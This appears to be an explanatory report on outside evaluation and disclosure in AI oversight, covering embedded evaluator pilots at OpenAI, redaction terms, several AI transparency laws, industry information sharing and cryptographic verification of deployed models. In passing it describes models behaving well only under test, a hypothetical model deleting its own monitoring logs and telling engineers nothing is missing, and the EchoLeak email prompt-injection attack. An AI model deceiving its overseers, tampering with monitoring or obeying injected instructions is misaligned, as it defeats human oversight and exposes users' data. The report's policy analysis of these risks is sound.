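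These arguments support different kinds of access. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, an evaluator needs to look inside the model, but could do this by running a program in an enclave. But the evidence of how a company responds to warnings is in emails, meeting notes and conversations. The need for this evidence seems to be the strongest reason for letting an outsider work in the company's offices.

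Apollo Research also wants outsiders to carry out what it calls training-run assessments, in which an evaluator can study intermediate versions of a model, its transcripts from training, the tasks and rewards that shaped it, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Almost all of this information would be valuable to a competitor. Apollo intends to do these assessments itself, so it has an interest in promoting them. Its argument for assessing models during training still holds, because a test of the final version cannot prevent an attack that an earlier version has already carried out.

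Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a way to limit such a broad investigation. The developer states its safety claims, and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify them and reports the result publicly. The claims define what is being tested, but the evaluator doesn't have to specify in advance what evidence to examine. Suppose a developer claims that it monitors all internal use of a model and provides a list of the systems it monitors. An evaluator who can see only the list can check each system on it, while one who can explore the company's network can also look for systems missing from it. Neither would be looking for dangers that the developer's claims don't mention, though the second might come across one.

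### Why developers hesitate

AI companies worry that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The copy problem is hardest to solve here, because evaluators remember what they saw even if the developer keeps their laptops in the building.

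An evaluator can leak a secret without meaning to. Suppose an evaluator learns from work with one developer that a certain training method makes models deceptive, and then asks a second developer whether it uses that method. By asking, the evaluator reveals something about the first developer. If the evaluator stays silent, the second developer may keep training deceptive models. METR has assessed both OpenAI and Anthropic, so evaluators may already face choices like this.

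Evaluators have rules to reassure developers. Apollo Research, for example, shares sensitive information with as few people as practical and bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. The developer still has to trust Apollo to follow these rules, which is a small version of the recursive oversight problem.

The public may worry instead that an evaluator is too close to the developer. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its evaluators, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's evaluation looks a lot like contract work. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is taking no payment for its evaluation, although OpenAI is providing devices, workspace and computing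 power.

### Two inquiries at OpenAI

Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, investigated the Hugging Face attack. They initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Even if all three had spent eight hours a day reading the agents' 70,000 messages and files, they would have had about seven seconds for each.

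They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they reported had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. If evaluators don't have time to read a huge archive, having access to it is not much better than seeing a small sample. The researchers got their extra days only because OpenAI chose to invite them back. A contract could instead let evaluators extend an inquiry if they find something unexpected.

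METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, between 21 July and 11 August, as a trial of embedded evaluation. According to The Straits Times, each organisation sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. These conditions protected OpenAI's files while letting the researchers read them.

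The publication terms were much stricter. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood released only a broad summary to the public, on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, though they had done so in some earlier evaluations. The evaluators said they expected greater transparency in future.

OpenAI could still use the full report to improve its safeguards, so the review may have made its systems safer. But the review did little to help the public judge OpenAI, because readers of the summary cannot tell whether OpenAI removed anything, or whether a missing passage would have revealed a trade secret or an embarrassing failure.

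### From a pledge to four pilots

Anthropic was the first to promise embedded evaluators access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise of "employee-like access" on 12 September 2026. Ten days later, OpenAI said outside groups would be able to assess its models during training, but it did not name any groups or give terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). On 16 November it announced agreements with four evaluators.

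Much of their work concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

| Evaluator | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | Selected models and intermediate versions, training data, the models' written reasoning and rewards, monitoring records, and authorised staff |
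| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that its own tests may have missed; a further study of monitoring may follow | Samples of intermediate versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour; six weeks | A handful of models and their written reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, and safety documents |
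| Goodfire | Help monitor and debug training runs by analysing the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, which Mother Jones criticises as vague |

Critics replied that this was far less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's alignment assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

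OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI presented the pilots as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement that several AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge, and worries that the company is backing away from it.

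Sources also disagree about how much credit OpenAI deserves. Mowshowitz thinks people should be happy that credible evaluators are doing useful work, since nobody forced OpenAI to let them in. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* argues that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, and reports that California had just sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Both could be partly right, because no law required these pilots but OpenAI had strong reasons to do something visible.

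"Employee-like access" is also an imprecise promise, since few employees of a large company can open every file. METR's October proposal gives a more useful standard, which is that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. By this standard, an evaluator studying deception would not need OpenAI's business plans, but would probably need the tasks and rewards that might have taught a model to deceive.

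### Who decides what to look at next

The terms of Apollo's pilot restrict it to agreed safety claims and to specific models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or reveal intellectual property. According to UA.News, OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot easily check OpenAI's reason for withholding a document it has never seen.

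OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx objects that employees "help you find your blind spots". An employee with a serious worry about the company may also be the least willing to let it know about the conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to staff it has not yet approved, which helps if they already know whom to ask for.

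According to Von Arx, none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, its office chat system. Slack is an extreme case of the bundling problem because a few remarks about a worrying model might be mixed with trade secrets, business plans and gossip. OpenAI therefore has good reason not to open all of it. Searching only for agreed words would reveal less, but might miss a problem that staff described in words the evaluators did not expect. OpenAI could perhaps open only the channels where staff discuss the training run under review.

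METR's agreement lets it study only the selected training run. Within that run, it can set its own priorities and use the results of one experiment to choose the next, subject to agreed limits on access, resources and safety. This flexibility seems better suited to an investigation than a fixed list of questions. However, a clue may point to something outside the run that METR can't study under the agreement, such as a monitor that failed in the same way on another model.

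Transluce can request more access as it goes along, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. This is a sensible way to handle unforeseen questions, because OpenAI can still protect a secret by refusing a request, but the public will learn that it refused.

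### Company confirmation

Conversations with employees raise a separate problem, because an engineer may be mistaken or may mention a trade secret in passing. Apollo cannot publish what it learns this way unless it can establish the fact independently or obtain a **company confirmation**, a formal statement by the developer that what its staff said is true. (OpenAI and Apollo call this an attestation.)

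Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm this, and can publish it if OpenAI does. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for a gap in the monitor's records and publish what it finds. If the records are unavailable, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and explain how this limits its conclusions.

When company confirmation works well, the public learns a fact without seeing the rest of the conversation, much as a licensing office can confirm someone's age. But unlike a licensing office, which usually has no reason to care how old someone is, OpenAI may care a great deal whether people know about the monitor.

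The right to report a refusal makes up for some of this. Suppose half of Apollo's requests concern embarrassing facts, and OpenAI refuses to confirm any of these. It also refuses 20% of harmless requests to protect trade secrets. When OpenAI refuses, the probability that the fact is embarrassing is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83%.

Readers would then be right to be suspicious, which gives OpenAI a reason to confirm as many harmless facts as it can. But if it refused 80% of the harmless requests, the probability would be only 56%, barely higher than before Apollo asked. A developer can therefore make its refusals less revealing by refusing often. An evaluator's report would be more useful if it gave the number of both requests and refusals.

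### Redaction and the right to explain it

Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the conditions and limits of Apollo's work "meta-transparency" and presents it as essential to the pilot.

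Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI will see the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". That phrase could cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees. Transluce can tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. Apollo's case for embedded evaluators rests partly on the danger from such models, so this restriction may hide the findings that matter most. The committee on the foundation's board, which Transluce describes as independent, will receive the unredacted report and could act on a serious finding. If it chose not to act, the public could not find out what its members had read.

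The terms agreed in 2026 have very different effects on what evaluators and the public can learn.

| Term | Can the evaluator see the evidence? | Can the public learn that something is missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators use the developer's devices on its premises | Yes | This term does not require anyone to leave anything out |
| The developer redacts the report, and the evaluator may explain the effect | Yes | Yes |
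| Staff remarks need company confirmation, and the evaluator may report a refusal | Yes | Yes |
| The evaluator may not publish results about internal models | Yes | Yes, but not what the evaluator found |
| The developer redacts the report, and the evaluator may not disclose this independently | Yes | Only if the developer agrees |
| Evaluators may speak freely only to approved staff | Only part of it | Yes, but nobody knows what other staff would have said |
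| The developer withholds documents | No | Yes, if the evaluator knows that the documents exist and may say so |

The first three terms separate evidence from secrets. The evaluator can base its conclusion on everything it has seen, and readers know roughly how much of the supporting evidence they are missing. The other four withhold evidence from the public, and in some cases from the evaluator too. Restrictions on what the evaluator can see generally do more damage than restrictions on what it can publish, because it can leave a trade secret out of an honest conclusion but cannot take account of a document it has never read. Restrictions on publishing become almost as bad when the evaluator cannot mention them.

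METR's November report on Anthropic examined how much the company was using AI to speed up the development of new models. According to NPR, the report made people in the field more worried that leading companies might soon have AI systems that can build more powerful ones on their own, and some called for new regulation. Making the findings public mattered because outsiders could not have reacted to them if METR had given them only to Anthropic.

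### The dispute over Apollo's access

Less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilots, Apollo complained publicly about its access. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI considered the whole assignment to cover "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had called the pilot an ambitious first step, but said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

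Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. Chen said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence the decision in public while the two sides were still talking.

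Whether this access is enough depends on the claim Apollo is testing. OpenAI's announcement listed four:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests do not provoke them to attempt it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

A large reinforcement learning run is good evidence about the first claim, at least for that stage of that model's training. It is weak evidence about the third, because a model might behave well throughout training and then misbehave when staff use it. Apollo would need records of internal use to check that. OpenAI had divided Apollo's work into two stages, so it may intend to provide more evidence later, but negotiating for it takes time out of a four-month pilot.

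Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot tell exactly where the limit is. Part of the difficulty may be Arrow's problem of judging information before seeing it. OpenAI may not want to share a record until Apollo shows that it matters, which Apollo may be unable to do without reading it. OpenAI could let a few Apollo staff read disputed records on its premises before anyone decides what Apollo can cite.

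Nightingale's researchers think the current access is insufficient and expect that Apollo will probably have to report an inconclusive result. Apollo's agreement allows it to publish that result and explain which limits caused it. Infobae found no date for the final report.

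## What must developers publish, and what may they withhold?

OpenAI could limit what Apollo saw because no law required the pilot. Where a law does apply, it specifies what a developer must disclose and usually divides the information by audience. Anyone can read a published summary, while a regulator receives more in confidence. An auditor, if the law requires one, may read documents that the regulator never sees.

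As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) bind the largest developers. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois will require developers to file basic details with the state from the same day, but its audits do not begin until 2028.

### The European Union

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also tell companies that build products on a model what it can and cannot do. Developers need not publish their fullest technical documentation, but they must give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request.

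The Commission's template for the public summary requires developers to disclose some useful facts but lets them keep others secret. A large developer that collected text from the web lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took. A newspaper can learn that its site was a major source, but not which articles the developer kept or how it filtered them. The owner of a small blog probably won't be able to tell whether the developer used it at all.

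A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries of these only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information first. Meta declined to sign the code when it appeared, but the Act still applies to developers that do not sign.

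artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* requires everyone involved in applying the EU AI Act to protect the information they obtain from developers, including trade secrets and source code. It also lets the Commission and national governments share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

An authority can obtain the source code of a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, only as a last resort. It must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions in Article 74, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The authority must need the code to judge whether the system complies, and must have exhausted tests and audits based on the developer's own documents, or found them insufficient. This is close to what advocates of structured transparency recommend, because the authority tries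 the less revealing methods first. The rule has little practical effect yet, because an amending law postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

### Three American states

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same figure as the cap in the treaty example. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires these large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report summarising their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

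Under California's SB 53, a developer need not publish a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use. Instead, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53 but requires the regulator to agree to any other schedule.

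Neither state requires an audit. California passed two laws in September 2026 on who may audit AI companies, but developers still do not have to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require an annual audit by a third party. The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including the full text of documents that the developer published with redactions. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings.

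Under the Illinois law, the auditor will know more than the state does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a redacted copy and, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* also notes, sends the redacted version to the state. The regulator can request access to the report, but the developer can redact that version as well. The law also exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected that the state might obtain one.

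| Law | What the public can read | What the regulator also receives | What an auditor can read | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Summary of training content | Technical documentation, on request | Article 53 requires no audit | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework and transparency reports, with redactions | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | No audit required | In force |
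| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | No audit required | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same kinds of document, plus a redacted audit report | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | Unredacted documents | Filing starts in January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 |

### The rules on redaction

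The three states have almost identical rules on redaction. A developer can remove information from a published document if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York version.

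A safety framework might therefore say, "We have removed the score at which we would delay a release, because people could use it to manipulate the test." Readers would then know that the score existed and could ask whether the reason for removing it made sense. Readers of METR and Redwood's public summary could not do that.

But developers can avoid redactions by writing less. SB 53 requires a summary of each risk assessment, and a summary can omit an awkward detail without leaving a visible gap. The ban on materially false or misleading statements limits this somewhat, since omitting the most alarming result could make a summary misleading. Omitting a weaker warning sign probably wouldn't violate the ban.

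It's also unclear who would catch an unjustified redaction in California. SB 53 requires the developer to keep the unredacted text but gives no official an express right to inspect it. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, presumably after obtaining the text in an investigation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeated violations.

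Illinois handles this better because its redaction rule is in the same section of the law as the audit, and the auditor has to check compliance with that whole section. An auditor could therefore compare the redacted and full versions of a document and report that a redaction was unnecessary, without revealing what was under it. Although none of the three laws requires it, the developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full text on the day it releases the redacted version, so that an auditor could later confirm that nobody had changed the original.

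### One incident under SB 53

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer discovers that a model its engineers use has been deleting entries from the log kept to monitor it, and has told them that nothing is missing. No one had set up a test to provoke this. SB 53 counts such deception as a "critical safety incident" if it shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The developer must initially make that judgment itself.

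1. *By 16 March*, the developer reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The reporting form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer does not have to attach the logs. If people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it would have had to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
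2. *After that*, the office must review the report. The office or the Attorney General can forward it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. They must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets and security.
3. *If a journalist or a rival asks for the report*, the state can refuse, because SB 53 exempts it from California's public records law. AT&T's competitors could not have used this law as they used the federal one.
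4. *In January 2028*, the office sends the legislature and the governor an annual report containing "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents. This may be the first sign of the incident that outsiders see.

| Who | What SB 53 lets them learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services | The date, a short description, why it qualifies, and whether the model was in internal use | Within 15 days |
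| Other parts of government | The same report, if somebody forwards it | No set time |
| The public | That an incident of some general kind occurred at an unnamed company | About ten months later |
| Rival companies | The same as the public, plus anything the developer chooses to tell them | About ten months later, or sooner if it tells them |

The anonymity may not last, because few companies train models this large. If the annual report mentioned one case of deception during internal use, a reader might remember which company had switched off its coding assistants in March. The office could describe incidents more vaguely, but the public would then learn even less. Differential privacy would not help much either when the count is only two or three.

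Employees can also report problems to the state. A developer may not prevent staff responsible for managing these risks from telling the Attorney General about a serious danger or a breach of the law, or punish them for doing so. An engineer who noticed the missing entries might not have that responsibility, but California's general whistleblower law could still protect the engineer for reporting that the company had broken the law.

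Developers do not have to report some other serious events to the state at all. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would count only if it involved qualifying deception or loss of control, or did harm on a catastrophic scale. The EU's code of practice is stricter. Developers that sign it are expected to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a theft of weights, within five days.

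Illinois and New York use the same definition of an incident as California but require developers to report one within 72 hours instead of 15 days (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A shorter deadline gives regulators more chance to act while the danger continues, although a developer may know little after three days. All three states allow developers to amend their reports later.

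*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer and colleagues, calls SB 53 a critical first step but says California still needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom has since proposed wider incident reporting and mandatory independent testing, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These recommendations have not become law.

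### What rivals tell one another

Rival developers may need the warning most. If one company's model has learned to delete its own monitoring logs, another company's model may have learned to do the same. The second company could check immediately if it knew about the first case, but SB 53 does not require anyone to tell it.

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by the AI industry, tries to fill this gap. Its director, in testimony to Congress (Meserole (2026)), named six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the members had signed an agreement by March 2025 to share certain information about their most advanced models. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* and Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describe what it covers:

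- *Vulnerabilities*, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.
- *Threats*, such as information about people trying to break into or manipulate a model.
- *Capabilities of concern*, such as a model's ability to help make weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act on its own.

The model that deleted its logs could fall under the third category, but the developer would not have to mention it. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary.

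The Forum reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this helped them make their models safer. This is plausible, since a company gains little from keeping a jailbreak secret while criminals use it against everyone. But outsiders have little evidence against which to check the Forum's account of its own success. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how members could enforce it. The commenter still thinks such a body could help, because a company's lawyers may be more willing to let it share safety research with a few rivals than publish it.

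Those lawyers have reason to be cautious, because antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree on, and a conversation about safety can easily turn into one about business. Suppose one developer warns another that its own new model can help people make weapons. The warning alone is fairly easy to defend, though it could reveal when the first developer planned to release the model. If both then agree to delay their releases by six months, customers have fewer products to choose from, and a court might see collusion.

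The other worry is liability. A developer that describes a flaw to five rivals creates a record that it knew about it. If the model later hurts someone, the victim's lawyers may obtain that record and ask why the company kept selling the product. A company that fears this may share less, or even avoid investigating.

The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on what the agreement should cover. In May 2026, it was still calling for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage responsible sharing (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2015, Congress passed a law that protected companies from some antitrust and liability claims when they exchanged information about cyber threats. A similar law for AI would need to be limited to information that helps protect the public, such as how a model escaped its monitoring,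 and exclude information such as next year's prices.

### What developers disclose in practice

The broadest measure of what companies publish is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which Alexander Wan and colleagues released in December 2025. It scores developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose where their training data came from. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the Index finished in the middle.

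Part of the fall may have come from changes the researchers made to the indicators between the two editions, but those changes don't explain the low average as easily. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, and the use and effects of their models.

The Index came out before SB 53 took effect, so it cannot show the law's effects. It also measures how much a company publishes, not whether the information is true or useful to an overseer. A developer could gain points for disclosures that don't help anyone judge whether its model is dangerous. It could also lose points for withholding details that mainly interest competitors.

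### Are trade secrets a good reason?

The best argument for withholding such details is that a developer's competitive edge may depend on them. Maienza, a lawyer at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, argues that this edge often comes from how the developer trained its system, not from the source code, and that developers therefore increasingly rely on trade secrets alongside or instead of patents. A patent holder can sue anyone who copies the published invention, but the law protects a trade secret only while it stays secret. Publishing a training method in a safety report would therefore end the developer's trade secret rights in it.

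Critics think companies can invoke trade secrets too easily. A post on Oxford Law Blogs argues that under the AI Act "the mere assertion of confidentiality often suffices to obstruct access", because a company needs little evidence to claim a trade secret, while a regulator can obtain disclosure only where it is "strictly necessary".

Article 78 does not quite support this objection. The words "strictly necessary" limit the data that authorities may request, but the article also requires officials to protect effective enforcement, including inspections and audits, as well as trade secrets. A company therefore cannot refuse a valid request simply by calling a document confidential. The objection still has some force in practice. Arrow's problem applies here too, and it favours the company, because an authority may find it hard to show that it strictly needs a document it has never read.

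The Transparency Index offers some evidence that developers withhold more than they need to. IBM scored 95 out of 100, which would be very unlikely if disclosure were ruinous. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may value openness, and it is not racing to build the most powerful model, so a rival would gain less from learning its training methods than from learning OpenAI's or Google's.

A trade-secret claim is strong for a new training method, which a rival could copy, but weaker for a model's effects on its users. Anthropic has published studies of how people use Claude without revealing how it trains the model, so other developers would need a better reason than trade secrecy for publishing nothing about how people use their models.

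## Who controls a private check, and can it be trusted?

A check can protect every trade secret and still mislead people. Suppose an evaluator runs a flawless double-blind test and finds that a model refuses to help with weapons. If the developer then releases a different version, the result is correct but doesn't apply to the model people are using. Private checks also depend on the people who make the chips and review the code. Whoever controls a check may later use it to look for something else, and the people it affects may never have agreed to it.

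### Tying a test to the model people use

In the protocol for the Gemini trial, as Trask, Messing and colleagues describe it, both sides can confirm what ran inside the enclave. None of the seven steps links the tested weights to the service that customers use. To make that link, an overseer would need four more things:

1. *A fingerprint of the whole system.* This has to cover the weights and also the hidden instructions, safety filters and settings that shape the model's answers. Otherwise the developer could keep the weights and remove a filter.
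2. *Evidence from the live service.* The service could run in an enclave that signs a report of the system's fingerprint, or the developer could produce zero-knowledge proofs for some of its answers.
3. *Checks that the developer cannot predict.* A developer that chooses which answers to prove can send those requests to the approved model and the rest to another. It should therefore commit to all its answers before the overseer picks some at random.
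4. *A rule for updates.* Every change produces a new fingerprint, so somebody has to decide which changes require a new test.

As with the chips in the treaty example, a few hundred random checks would probably be enough to catch an unapproved model that gave 1% of the answers. But they would probably miss a different model that the developer gave to a single customer, such as an army, and they would not cover models that only the developer's staff use.

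A matching fingerprint shows which system is running, but not how it will behave on inputs the test did not include. Forough and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a 2025 attack in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak sensitive data without the user doing anything. Such an attack can succeed even when the software is exactly what an evaluator approved, because a language model may follow instructions hidden in the text it reads.

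### Missing records

A proof about a set of records does not show that the set is complete. Suppose a developer receives 5,000 complaints about its chatbot, deletes the 50 most serious and commits to the rest. It can then prove that hardly any of the remaining complaints involve dangerous advice.

A method used in elections could partly solve this problem. Trask and colleagues describe verified voting, in which the authority publishes the result with cryptographic evidence that lets each voter confirm that the count included their vote. A developer could similarly give everyone who complains a receipt and publish a cryptographic commitment that lets them check that their complaint is in the set. The fifty deleted complaints are 1% of the total, so if a few hundred randomly chosen complainants checked their receipts, they would probably expose the deletion.

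This works because someone outside the company holds a receipt for each record. An entry in an internal log, such as a warning that a model tried to switch off its monitor, has no such receipt. For those records, an overseer still needs an inspector, an independent monitoring device or an employee willing to speak.

### Where the trust goes

An enclave reduces the need to trust the developer, but it requires both sides to trust the chip manufacturer, the cloud company and the people who review the code. If a chip's secret numbers leaked, or the manufacturer mishandled the keys it uses to certify its chips, an enclave's signed report would no longer prove anything.

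Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that their approach requires only limited trust. Outsiders cannot inspect the chip's lowest-level software, but it is the same for every user of that hardware, so a cloud company cannot alter it to target one customer. If outsiders can rebuild the rest of the software from public code, one honest person who finds a mismatch can expose a substitution.

Researchers have nevertheless broken the guarantees of enclaves from several manufacturers. Intel and AMD have responded to some of this work by saying that their products are not designed to prevent attacks that require physical access to the machine. That limit may be reasonable for a bank renting a server from a cloud company with no interest in its data. It is more worrying in AI oversight, because the developer may own the building that houses the machine, as Google did in the Gemini trial.

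Code reviewers can also miss back doors. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) repeats a story from a book by the journalist Nicole Perlroth. Robert Morris, a chief scientist at the US National Security Agency (NSA), was certain that the agency could find any back door hidden in a program of under 10,000 lines. James Gosler, of Sandia National Laboratories, hid some in a program of under 3,000 lines, and Morris's elite team could not find them. An enclave's operating system alone is far longer than Gosler's program.

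Manufacturers can have secret loyalties as well. For decades, American and German intelligence services covertly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption equipment to non-aligned countries. A government that remembers this may not trust a chip to verify an AI treaty, even if the chip comes from a neutral country.

Moving trust can still be worthwhile if several parties would then have to conspire to break the check. Suppose three organisations each have a 5% chance of being corrupt. If any one could break the check alone, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If all three would have to take part, the chance that all are corrupt is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The second figure assumes that no single party has a shortcut, such as an undiscovered back door, and that the organisations are independent, which they may not be if one government can give orders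 to all three.

### Apple's plan to scan photographs

Control of a check matters even if the technology works as intended. In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to find known images of child sexual abuse on its customers' devices. Abelson and colleagues explain how it would have worked:

1. Child protection organisations would supply fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple would use only those supplied by organisations in two separate jurisdictions.
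2. If a user had turned on iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, the device would compare their photos with the list. It would use a type of fingerprint that stays the same when someone resizes a picture or makes other small changes.
3. Encryption would hide any matches from the user, and also from Apple until there were at least 30.
4. Apple could then see low-resolution copies of the matching photos. Its servers would make a second comparison, and an employee would review the results before Apple reported anyone.

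Apple's system looks like a good example of structured transparency, because Apple would learn about large collections of abuse images and almost nothing about anyone else's photos. Abelson and colleagues, a group of 14 security experts that includes the cryptography pioneers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, praised Apple for publishing its design. They said Apple had used some of the best people in the field, but concluded that the system was not secure or trustworthy.

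Their main objection was that only Apple's policy limited what the system looked for. A government could order Apple to add pictures of protesters to the list, lower the threshold of 30, or scan photos that users had never chosen to upload. The rule about two jurisdictions would not help much if allies such as Russia and Belarus submitted the same list. Apple had given in to governments before, moving its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company and removing an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

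The wider use they feared also had a precedent. In 2009, China required all new PCs to include a program called Green Dam. It was supposed to filter pornography, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities.

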